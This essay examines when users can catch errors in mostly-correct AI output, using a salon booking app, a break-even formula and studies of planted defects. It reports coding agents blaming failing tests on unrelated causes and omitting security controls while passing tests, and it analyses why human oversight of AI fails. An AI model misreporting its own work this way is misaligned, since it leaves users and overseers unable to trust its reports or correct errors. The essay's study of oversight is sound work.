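# Relying on users to correct generative models that are mostly right

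## What it means to rely on users to catch a model's mistakes

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. Much of their output is right, but some is wrong, and the errors tend to look just like the rest. Many products leave users to find the errors, often with a small-print warning that the model can make mistakes.

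Suppose the owner of a small hair salon asks a coding tool for an app that lets customers book appointments. When a calendar appears a few minutes later, she books herself in for Tuesday at ten. The slot turns grey and she gets a confirmation email. She now has to decide whether the app is right without being able to read its code.

The tool uses a *mostly correct model*, one whose outputs are right often enough to be useful but not often enough to use unchecked where mistakes matter. She is part of a *human in the loop* arrangement, in which a person reviews, chooses or changes the model's output before it takes effect. She is a *non-expert* in code, someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the output directly. She can still judge the *rendered output*, which is what a program or design produces when it runs or appears on a screen, here the calendar, the grey slot and the email. If the tool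 shows her two versions of the calendar to choose between, each version is a *candidate*.

Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the output as much as on the person. The salon owner will see at once that a half-hour slot in the app is too short for colouring hair, while a professional programmer reviewing the app could easily miss the mistake.

Mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. If pressing "Book" brings up an error message, that is a *visible failure*, a mistake that comes with its own signal, and the user needs no training to notice it. A *silent defect* leaves the output looking finished and passes whatever checks the user can see. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, uses a stricter definition, in which the faulty component "reported nothing: no compiler error, no assembler warning, no CPU exception." Plenty of mistakes do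 produce a signal, including forty defects in that project that came to light at build time, mostly because the compiler rejected the code. But an agent that builds and runs its own work can fix many such failures before anyone else sees them, so the mistakes that reach a user are likely to be harder to notice.

*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, goes further and argues that such code tends to fail silently. In the booking app, the email service might fail and the code might discard the error, while the screen still shows "Booking confirmed". *AIRA* presents this as a pattern that engineers come to notice, which is weaker evidence than a count.

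*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. The term describes an outcome and doesn't imply that the user was careless. An owner who tests her app for an hour and accepts it even though it is broken has over-relied just as much as one who accepts it without looking.

### Suspecting, finding, repairing and stopping

To correct a model, a user has to suspect that something may be wrong, find the error, fix it, and know when to stop checking. People tend to call all this "checking the output", as if it were one skill.

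Users can sometimes correct a model's draft easily. Suppose a salon owner asks for a letter to her landlord confirming a meeting on 12 March, and the draft says 21 March. She arranged the meeting, so she suspects the mistake and finds it in the same moment, as she reads the date. She fixes it by retyping two digits. She can also easily tell when to stop checking, because a one-page letter holds perhaps five facts and she knows them all.

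Now suppose the booking app stores names and telephone numbers, and the model left out the rule that lets each customer see only her own bookings. Nothing looks wrong on the screen, so to suspect the mistake, the owner would have to know that apps need such rules and that a model might omit one. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines insecure agent-written code that passes its tests. It classifies 22 instances, 12.9 percent of its total, as cases where the agent left out an entire security control that the task required and the existing code did not suggest. Real users also face this problem. Some app-building tools left apps open to the public unless the user changed a setting, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026).

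Suppose a friend warns her that the app may have this mistake. To find it, she has to sign in as one customer and try to open another customer's booking, perhaps by changing a number in the web address. If she manages that and asks the tool for a repair, the other customer's booking disappears from the page. She can't tell from her screen whether the tool added the missing rule or only hid the booking, leaving the data open to anyone who requests it directly. She also has no clear point at which to stop checking, because she can't infer from one missing rule how many others are missing.

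So the same person, using the same model, can correct the letter completely but the app hardly at all. She can also notice a mistake in the app without being able to explain it. If two customers turn up for the same appointment, she knows the app is wrong but has no idea why.

Knowing how to program helps, but the steps remain separate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python short programming tasks to do with a coding agent, and planted defects in some of the agent's work. One task was to reconcile a club member's charges into a running total. The planted defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and neither might a reasonable test with a cancelled charge. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.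 To find the defect by testing, participants therefore first had to consider that refunds might be handled incorrectly.

Across the tasks, some participants failed to recognise the defect even after producing a result that exposed it. Others recognised it but failed to fix it. Participants also misjudged when to stop checking. One had been told in the instructions that the built-in checks covered only basic functionality, but recalled of those checks and the test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

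A check can also pass because two errors cancel out, and *TinyMonOS* gives an example. A multiplication instruction dropped one of its numbers, so the program computed the wrong position in a list. Nobody noticed, because the code that wrote to the list and the code that read from it used the same wrong formula. Such a test shows only that the program is internally consistent. The salon owner's trial booking is the same sort of test. If the app stores every appointment an hour early and adds the hour back when displaying it, every screen she sees will be right. The mistake will show up only when the appointments are sent outside the app, such as to the calendar on a customer's phone.

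An agent's assurance that its own work is fine is weak evidence, which makes it hard for users to leave the checking to the model. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add to a program in stages, agents missed their own earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so models, like people, can notice an error without repairing it. When a stage ended with a failing test, the agents usually attributed the failure to something unrelated or older (321 stages out of 367). In only 23 of those 321 had they first run the same test on the starting code to see whether it already failed there. These are benchmark tasks, and a separate model with fresh instructions might do better as a reviewer.

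### Evans on products, Karpathy on the loop

Product designers were asking how to handle this problem well before most of the experiments existed. In *Building AI products*, published in June 2024, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes asking ChatGPT how to apply for an Indian visa just after spending an hour on the online application. Most of the points in its answer were partly or completely wrong. He could tell only because he had just been through the process, whereas people usually ask that question because they haven't.

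Evans thought one could treat such failures as a scientific problem and wait for better models, or treat them as a product problem and work out how to build useful mass-market products around models that one should presume will get things wrong. He complained that a chatbot gives one answer in faultless prose, so it looks certain when the model is not, whereas a search engine returns ten links, which suggests that the answer is probably among them. He also complained that a chatbot's blank box accepts any question but gives the user no hint of which questions are good ones.

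He described two alternatives to the general chatbot. One is a narrow tool that confines the model to one domain and adds buttons and forms that show the user what it is for. One of his examples was a tool that suggests fifty ideas for marketing a product, where nobody would think to ask about appendicitis. The other alternative hides the model inside ordinary software, so the user never sees a prompt or an output and may not know that a model is involved.

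Who checks the output depends on the design. With the general chatbot, the user does all the checking. The marketing tool also relies on the user, but a marketer can easily check its suggestions because a bad idea takes only a few seconds to read and discard. With the hidden model, the user has nothing to inspect, so the developer must catch the mistakes unless they do little harm. Evans also observed that the same output could be a good or a bad result depending on why the user wanted it, so a designer can't determine whether a result is good by measuring the model alone.

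The best-known description of this division of labour comes from *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk that Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, gave to students at a startup event in June 2025. He said that the model generates and the person verifies, and that it is in everyone's interest for this loop to run as fast as possible.

Karpathy had two ways to speed up the loop of generating and checking. One was to make checking visual. Reading text is slow, but a programmer can quickly take in a change to a file when additions appear in green and deletions in red, and can accept or reject it with a keystroke. The other was to keep the model "on the leash". A thousand-line change may arrive instantly, but nothing is gained because the person still has to make sure that it introduces no bugs or security holes. Karpathy said he worked in small steps, one concrete thing at a time,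 and wrote more precise requests because vague ones are more likely to produce results that fail the check and restart the loop. He also wanted products to have an "autonomy slider" that lets the user decide how much to hand over, from completing a line of code to changing a whole project.

This is good advice for someone who can read the change. The salon owner can't read the code in the red and green lines, and smaller steps give her more changes to approve that she cannot judge. Only the visual part of the advice helps her, and only when she is looking at the running app. Even for experts, a display of changes shows only what the model added or removed, so it won't reveal a missing access rule, however small the steps are.

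Karpathy saw the danger of judging a technology by one good trial. He recalled that a flawless half-hour ride in a self-driving car in 2013 convinced him the technology was imminent, yet engineers were still working on it twelve years later. Wang (2025) quotes his formula in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". A demonstration, such as a test booking for Tuesday at ten, has to work only once, but a product has to work every time.

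Both accounts are now old, and the work people give to models has grown a great deal since. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was added to the chart in August 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models had reached about a working week by November 2026.

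Users still need to check the work of models that can complete longer tasks. At even odds of success, half of the attempts fail, and ordinary users lack the automatic scoring that METR uses to identify the failures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the tasks models complete reliably in real use are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's own figures give this some support. Its agents finish 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The research group Epoch AI also tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard it sets for employees. Users now have more to check at once. Karpathy worried about a thousand lines at a time, and a week's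 work can be far more than that.

His loop depends on users being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones when the product presents them well. The evidence has to show for which outputs, users and interfaces this checking works. Checking works if the person rejects what is wrong, accepts what is right, and ends up with something correct for less effort than the alternatives would take. By that standard, checking may not be worth the effort at all. Many studies measure only whether people noticed a mistake, but a salon owner can notice a double booking when two customers arrive for the same chair, after the mistake has already caused a problem.

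## Theory: when checking pays and when it cannot

A user who checks a model's work can remove errors, but can also add them by "correcting" things that were right. Four numbers are enough to work out which effect is larger.

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let d be the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the user notices, and let r be the share of the errors she notices that she *repairs*, meaning she turns the wrong output into a right one. Let f be the share of right outputs that she spoils. This can be smaller than the *false alarm rate*, the share of right outputs that she wrongly rejects or changes, because some needless changes do no harm.

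After checking, the share of outputs that are wrong is

e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)f

The first part covers mistakes that remain because she missed them or failed to fix them, and the second covers mistakes she introduced. Checking therefore reduces errors only if e·d·r is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Take a user who notices half of the wrong outputs and repairs four-fifths of those, so that d·r is 0.4, and who spoils 2 percent of the right ones. These rates are invented for illustration (experiments have measured real ones). Per 100 outputs, she gets these results:

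| Wrong before checking | Errors removed | Errors introduced | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

She is equally skilled in every row. As the model improves, she has fewer errors to remove and more correct outputs to spoil, so her checking first helps, then makes no difference, and then does harm. It breaks even when the model's error rate is f/(f + d·r), which for her is about 4.8 errors per 100 outputs.

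The same logic applies when a model does the checking. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that if 10 percent of the answers are wrong, a checker must be more than 90 percent accurate to be useful, because accepting every answer would already be 90 percent accurate.

The user can avoid this problem by spoiling fewer correct outputs. If she changes an output only when she can show that it is wrong, for example by finding the right date in her diary, f might fall to 0.2 percent. Checking the best model in the table would then reduce errors from 1 to 0.8 per 100 outputs.

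She can also end up with fewer errors by checking only some outputs. Suppose an automatic test flags 10 of every 100 outputs from the middle model, and those 10 contain 3 of the 5 errors. If she checks only those 10, about 3.9 errors remain, compared with 4.9 if she checks all 100, and she does a tenth of the work. This helps only if flagged outputs are more likely to contain errors. A model's own assessment of its work may be a poor basis for flagging, since the coding agents in *FeatureArc* rarely detected their own earlier errors.

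The formula counts a mistake that she notices but can't repair as an error. That is right if she has to use the output anyway. If she can do without the output, noticing the mistake is enough to avoid the harm.

### What a check costs

Checking also takes time. Let c be the cost of one check and L the loss from one error, and assume that missed and introduced errors do equal damage. Checking pays if

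L × [e·d·r − (1 − e)f] > c

If a check takes five minutes, 100 checks take 500. With the worst model in the table, 100 checks remove a net 6.4 errors, so checking is worthwhile if the loss from an error exceeds about 78 minutes of the user's time. With the middle model, they remove a net 0.1 errors, so the loss would have to exceed 83 hours. With the best model, checking is not worthwhile however large the loss L is, because raising L also raises the damage from the errors she introduces.

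In practice, different errors rarely do equal harm. A missing access rule in the salon's booking app could expose every customer's telephone number, while a needless edit might only misplace a button. Checking can then be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors.

These points support the objection that unchecked acceptance isn't always a failing. If a tool is reliable and checking is slow, not checking can be rational, even though it will sometimes lead to over-reliance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on coding agents, argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, skimming becomes rational even for programmers who mean to review code carefully. It recommends making verification less burdensome than uncritical acceptance. Since accepting takes one keystroke, this makes sense only if the comparison includes the expected loss from accepting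 a defect.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops the objection into a formal model. An employee can do a task herself, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. Checking harder catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and she redoes the task whenever she catches one. She chooses whatever suits her best.

In the worked example, the employee succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent, and she values success 14 units more than failure. If she cannot catch the AI's mistakes, the lower success rate reduces her expected payoff by 1.4 units (10 percent of 14) for each task she hands over. She therefore hands over any task that would take her more than 1.4 units of effort, and her success rate on those tasks drops to 65 percent.

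Now suppose the AI's success rate improves to 70 percent. She now loses only 0.7 units by handing over a task, so she also hands over the tasks that take between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort, which she used to do herself. The AI's improvement therefore lowers her success rate on those tasks from 75 to 70 percent. She gains from the change, but her employer, who values success at 26 units, loses. An employee who is good at checking can do better with the AI than without it.

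Huang and colleagues also show how one might estimate these quantities, using data on a clinician diagnosing 38 cases. The clinician fully matched the experts' diagnoses in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched them in 14. The AI's help cut the time per case by about a third. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. They offer the exercise only as an illustration, and differences of two or three cases can't establish much.

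So the objection is sound, within limits. Skipping a check may be rational for the user but bad for whoever bears the loss. *AI Debt*, an article on the hidden costs of generative AI, argues that the burden of verification often falls on someone other than the person who used the tool. The salon owner's customers never agreed to skip a security check. The owner also needs a fair idea of e to choose well, and she is unlikely to get one if she never checks anything. An occasional check is worth more than the formula implies, because she also learns from it how reliable the tool is.

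Checking a model's output can be worthwhile even when using the model isn't. Using the model is worthwhile only if the effort of prompting and checking, plus the harm from the remaining errors, is less than the effort and harm of doing the job some other way. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that legal work often fails this test. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so the more they use AI to save time, the more they have to verify by hand, and the net value is often negligible. The argument is based on professional duties rather than measurements, and it is strongest for tasks like legal research, where checking repeats much of the original work.

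Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, discusses this *verification burden* more generally in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), carried by the Kansas Press Association. She cites a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed they had been faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then. She also cites productivity gains in office work, and says the evidence doesn't establish a universal verification "tax".

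### When errors become rare

The table holds d constant as the model improves. In practice d may fall too, because people are bad at watching for rare events.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem, written when computers were taking over the control of factories and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the human operator, which usually includes watching for failures. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Operators also won't monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

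She also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator could tell which of the system's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". Operators who only watch also lose the skills they would need to step in, and she worried that the plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Christian Catalini, whose work MIT Sloan describes, similarly worries that AI is taking over the entry-level jobs in which people learned to check work by doing it. He calls this the "missing junior loop".

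The half-hour limit on vigilance matters less for someone reading a letter, who can take a break and come back to it. Her point about long good records applies more directly, because a user whose last two hundred answers were right has repeatedly found checking unnecessary.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had people look for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The researchers thought that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search a little sooner, until they stop before they would have found the target.

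Part of the effect may come from people answering too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to find a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2 percent of the images contained a tool, people without that key missed 31 percent of the tools. People with it missed 10 percent, and would have missed 27 percent without their corrections. Many had seen the tool just as they pressed "absent". With ten people in each group, the study was too small to show that rarity has no effect on people who can correct themselves, but its results are a good reason to provide an undo button.

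Later work suggests that hasty responses are only part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mostly to drifting attention. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, says that experts missed 30 percent of cancers when cancer was as rare as it is in the clinic, and 12 percent of the same cancers when they were common. However, an older radiology study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found no significant effect of prevalence.

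The rarity of each kind of error may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. By analogy, a user who regularly catches wrong dates might still overlook a missing access rule if such omissions are rare, even if the model makes many mistakes overall.

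But the search experiments also give some reason for optimism, because rarity lowers f too. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people typically find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Among Fleck and Mitroff's participants who couldn't correct themselves, false alarms fell from 0.7 percent to 0.06 percent as tools became rare. If we put their rates for rare tools into the error formula and assume that users repair every mistake they notice, checking would cut errors from 2 in 100 to about 0.7. The bottom row of the table, where checking more than doubles the errors, depends on f staying at 2 percent.

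I would expect f to fall less for users of AI than for people hunting for a hammer.

Most people know what a hammer looks like, but almost any sentence in a legal memo can seem suspicious to a reader who isn't a lawyer.

Planting extra errors might keep people alert, but it could also raise false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the search for rare targets, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. For the middle model in the table, raising d·r from 0.4 to 0.6 would bring no benefit if it also raised f from 2 percent to just over 3. Bainbridge opposed making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She preferred automatic systems that "fail obviously",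 which would turn silent defects into visible failures.

### Outputs that are cheaper to check than to make

Checking an output is most attractive when it takes much less work than producing it. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a puzzle can take half an hour, but anyone can confirm a solution in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Computer scientists study this gap through P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

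Davidson and colleagues distinguish this computational gap from a factual one, in which recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and an aesthetic one, in which people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. The salon owner benefits from the aesthetic gap when she looks at her booking page. She couldn't have built it, but she can see at a glance that the text is too small or the calendar covers the menu.

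Other outputs have little or no such gap. If a model states that a tenant may withhold rent and cites a case, the user can confirm in a minute that the case exists. Confirming that the case supports the claim, and that no later case overturned it, takes much of the research the user hoped to avoid. A user can check each sentence in a summary of a 300-page file against the source, but has to read the file to find what the summary left out.

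Security is even harder to check. One successful break-in disproves the claim that "nobody can see another customer's bookings", but even a hundred failed attempts can't prove it, because there may be a way in that nobody has tried.

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods, which buyers can inspect beforehand, from experience goods, which they can judge only after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. The typical credence good is a repair, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A driver whose car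 runs well after a mechanic replaced a part often can't tell whether the part needed replacing.

The booking app is all three kinds of good. Its layout is a search good. Its handling of appointment times is an experience good, since the owner will discover a double booking when two customers arrive for the same appointment. Its security is a credence good, because someone could copy the customer list without her ever knowing. For security, d is close to zero however long she looks at the screen, and she learns nothing about e from using the app.

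Economists who study credence goods, such as car repair, worry mainly about sellers who profit from the buyer's ignorance. They have examined remedies like liability and reputation, which don't require the driver to learn about engines. Similar remedies might also help with generative models, whereas a warning that the model can make mistakes leaves the user to judge whether its output is right.

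### Checking has no obvious end

Even when each check takes little effort, the user has to decide how many to do. Feigh observes that people generally know when something they are making is done, or at least good enough. Someone checking for errors doesn't know whether there is one, where it might be or what it would look like, so she has no similar way to tell when to stop.

Passing a check is weaker evidence that an output is correct than a user might think. Suppose one output in five is wrong and a check catches half of the wrong ones. If the check never flags a correct output, an output that passes still has a one-in-nine chance of being wrong.

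Repeated checking helps only up to a point. If the user in the table checks the worst model's outputs repeatedly, equally well each time, the errors fall from 20 in 100 to 13.6, then 9.9, then 7.7. They never fall below about 4.8, the break-even point, where she would spoil as many outputs as she repairs. In practice, the gains probably shrink faster, because the first round removes the mistakes that are easiest to see. A different kind of check, such as running the program instead of rereading it, may help more than a fourth reading.

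A user who finds an error still has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had identified when fixing it took more work. This lowers r in the formula. Feigh adds that writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong, which makes checking easy to skip next time.

### Do products give users the means to check?

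Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI interfaces and guidelines tell users to "audit", "review" and "double-check", but that the mechanisms for doing so effectively are "virtually absent". Users of agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, must also approve actions along the way, and they stop paying attention after enough requests. This position paper relies on argument and other people's studies.

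The claim is too strong for programmers, who can check the model's work, though imperfectly, by running tests, reviewing the changes and reading the code. It is about right for the salon owner, who has no way to double-check her app's security even if a message tells her to.

Their second claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on AI lose the skill and attention that checking requires, so they get worse at checking the longer they do it. They cite loss of skill among users of automation, reports from developers who feel distant from the code they review, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people who let AI do a task for them, which isn't the same as checking its work. Someone who checks carefully might even learn from it. The claim also applies mainly to experts, since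 a salon owner who could never read code has no such skill to lose.

They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions across many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and can't relieve the fatigue of a long session.

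The third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that no one has demonstrated such models and that some failures will always remain. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that users should look for those failures. If the remaining errors are rare and users spoil enough correct outputs, asking everyone to check everything makes matters worse. Their reply supports having some way to catch the errors, such as an automatic test or a paid specialist.

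Their proposed remedies vary in the same way. Automated pre-checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval save the user's attention for the outputs that need it, as the flags described earlier do. Asking users to record their own answer before seeing the model's could raise d, but it can take almost as much work as doing the task without the model. Planting errors would at least measure d, which few users know about themselves, although a user who wrongly changes a correct output while looking for planted errors adds to f. Other proposals, such as rotating reviewers and separating the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from it, need an organisation with several people, so they don't suit the salon owner, who is both the user and the reviewer and wants the app finished by Friday.

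## Laboratory experiments: how often people notice mistakes

In ordinary work nobody can count the mistakes a user misses, because she treats them as correct outputs. Experimenters can plant mistakes themselves, so they know which outputs are wrong and can count how many mistakes a person notices, how many she repairs and how many correct outputs she rejects.

*Looks Fine to Me*, the source of the refund defect described earlier, is a detailed experiment of this kind with a coding agent. Dissanayake and colleagues recruited 36 people aged 19 to 35, of whom 6 rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each had six tasks of the sort a gym's software might need, such as building a waiting list or merging class times. Participants read a brief and asked the agent to write the code. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent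 and run some built-in checks. The code had to pass those checks before they could hand it in.

The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a defect that the built-in checks missed. In the remaining two, it failed the checks and included a comment explaining the problem. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and showed participants their results after the first three.

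Participants readily identified the visible failures. They did much worse with the silent defects, resolving only 28 of 71, or 39 percent.

### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, suppose the gym charges a member £40 and later refunds it in full. The agent's code ignores the refund, so a participant who tests this case sees a total of 40. She still has to realise that 40 is wrong, find the line that skips refunds, change it to subtract them and rerun the test.

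Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases through steps like these:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Total (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the built-in checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Resolved it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

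Participants resolved two more defects without passing through every stage, which brings the total to 28.

Laziness explains few of the misses, since participants relied on the built-in checks alone in only six cases. The largest group of misses came from participants who checked without a particular risk in mind. They reran an existing example, or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. Others tested something sensible, but the part they tested worked correctly. In five cases, evidence of the defect was on the screen, but the participant didn't understand what it meant.

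If we count the two extra cases, participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45 percent) and repaired 28 of those (88 percent). They therefore repaired 39 percent of all the defects, close to the 40 percent assumed in the worked example on when checking is worthwhile. For people who can program, then, most of the difficulty was in noticing the defects. A salon owner who noticed the same refund error would have to rely on the agent to repair it. The experiment gives no figure for how often participants broke correct code, so we can't tell whether their checking did more good than harm.

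Participants resolved 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they chose better what to check and interpreted what they found more accurately. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Suspicion may also have contributed, because participants had just seen their first-round results, and one said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is therefore the better guide to how an unsuspecting user performs, although participants had read the warning about the built-in checks in that round too.

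The rate also depended heavily on the defect. Participants resolved nine of the twelve billing defects but only one of twelve in the task that merged overlapping class times. The code in that task also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became a single two-hour class. The word "refund" in a brief could prompt participants to test one, but they had to think of the back-to-back case themselves. The 39 percent is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and six others could have produced a very different number.

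### Skill, confidence and time

Beginners resolved 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The beginner and advanced groups were tiny, and the beginners' figure rests on about a dozen defects, but one would expect more skilled programmers to do better. Even the advanced programmers left more than two in five defects unresolved. People who often handed long tasks to an AI agent were not detectably better at finding its mistakes, which is some evidence that using these tools doesn't by itself teach people to check them.

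Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. After 34 of 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results barely changed their confidence, which averaged 4.17 before and 4.09 after on the silent-defect tasks. Participants would therefore usually have answered yes if a product had asked "Are you sure?" before accepting the work.

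Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, as long as each answer was compared with the same person's other answers. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

Participants also took longer when they succeeded, spending 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes of looking would have caught the missed defects. But successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 percent against 43 percent), which fits with stopping to read and think. Participants wore smart glasses and a sports watch, but neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably showed who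 was about to miss a defect.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between. A failure seems to make people more careful, and a single success seems to be enough to relax them again. This would be a much faster version of the complacency Bainbridge worried about in operators whose system has long worked acceptably.

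That would matter a great deal for products if it held up, but the 9.1 percent comes from only six people. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, though it only just reached statistical significance. Over the whole session, participants caught about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

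### Rejecting things that were right

Someone who rejects everything will have a high detection rate, so judging how well people check also requires the false alarm rate. Two other experiments measured it.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people can review these short statements instead of the whole program. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong.

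In one example from the paper, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model's assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. If the only close pair in the list is two 2s, the function correctly reports it, but the assertion wrongly fails. The assertion looks correct unless the reader thinks of a list with duplicates.

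The programmers detected 49 percent of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26 percent of the correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. When Kaufman and colleagues asked ten developers to think aloud, many compared the assertion with the documentation piece by piece. This works well for confirming that each piece is there, but less well for finding an input on which the pieces fail together.

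False alarms were less common in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors planted in the system's ratings and objected to 10 percent of the ratings that were right. They caught 29 percent of the ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. They often recognised a bad rating without changing their own.

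We can apply the break-even formula from the previous section to these figures if we assume that people change everything they object to, and that each change repairs a wrong output or spoils a right one. The programmers' checking would then reduce errors only if more than about 35 in 100 assertions were wrong. For the video raters, the threshold would be about 19 in 100. A model that people call mostly correct may well make fewer errors than that. Real users would do less damage than this calculation implies, because a programmer who doubts an assertion can test it before changing it. But doubt alone still seems a poor reason to edit a model's work.

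### Doctors and a failing classifier

Users also have to notice when a reliable system becomes unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The AI was a classifier rather than a generative model, and it labelled each recording "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers edited its recommendations by hand to control how often they were wrong.

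The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The participants listened to 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, after reading that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier testing. The AI was right on 90 percent of the recordings in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

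As the AI's accuracy fell, the participants' fell too, from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. They resisted some of its mistakes, since following it every time would have given them a score of zero in the last block. But from the second block onwards they did worse than people who judged the same recordings unaided.

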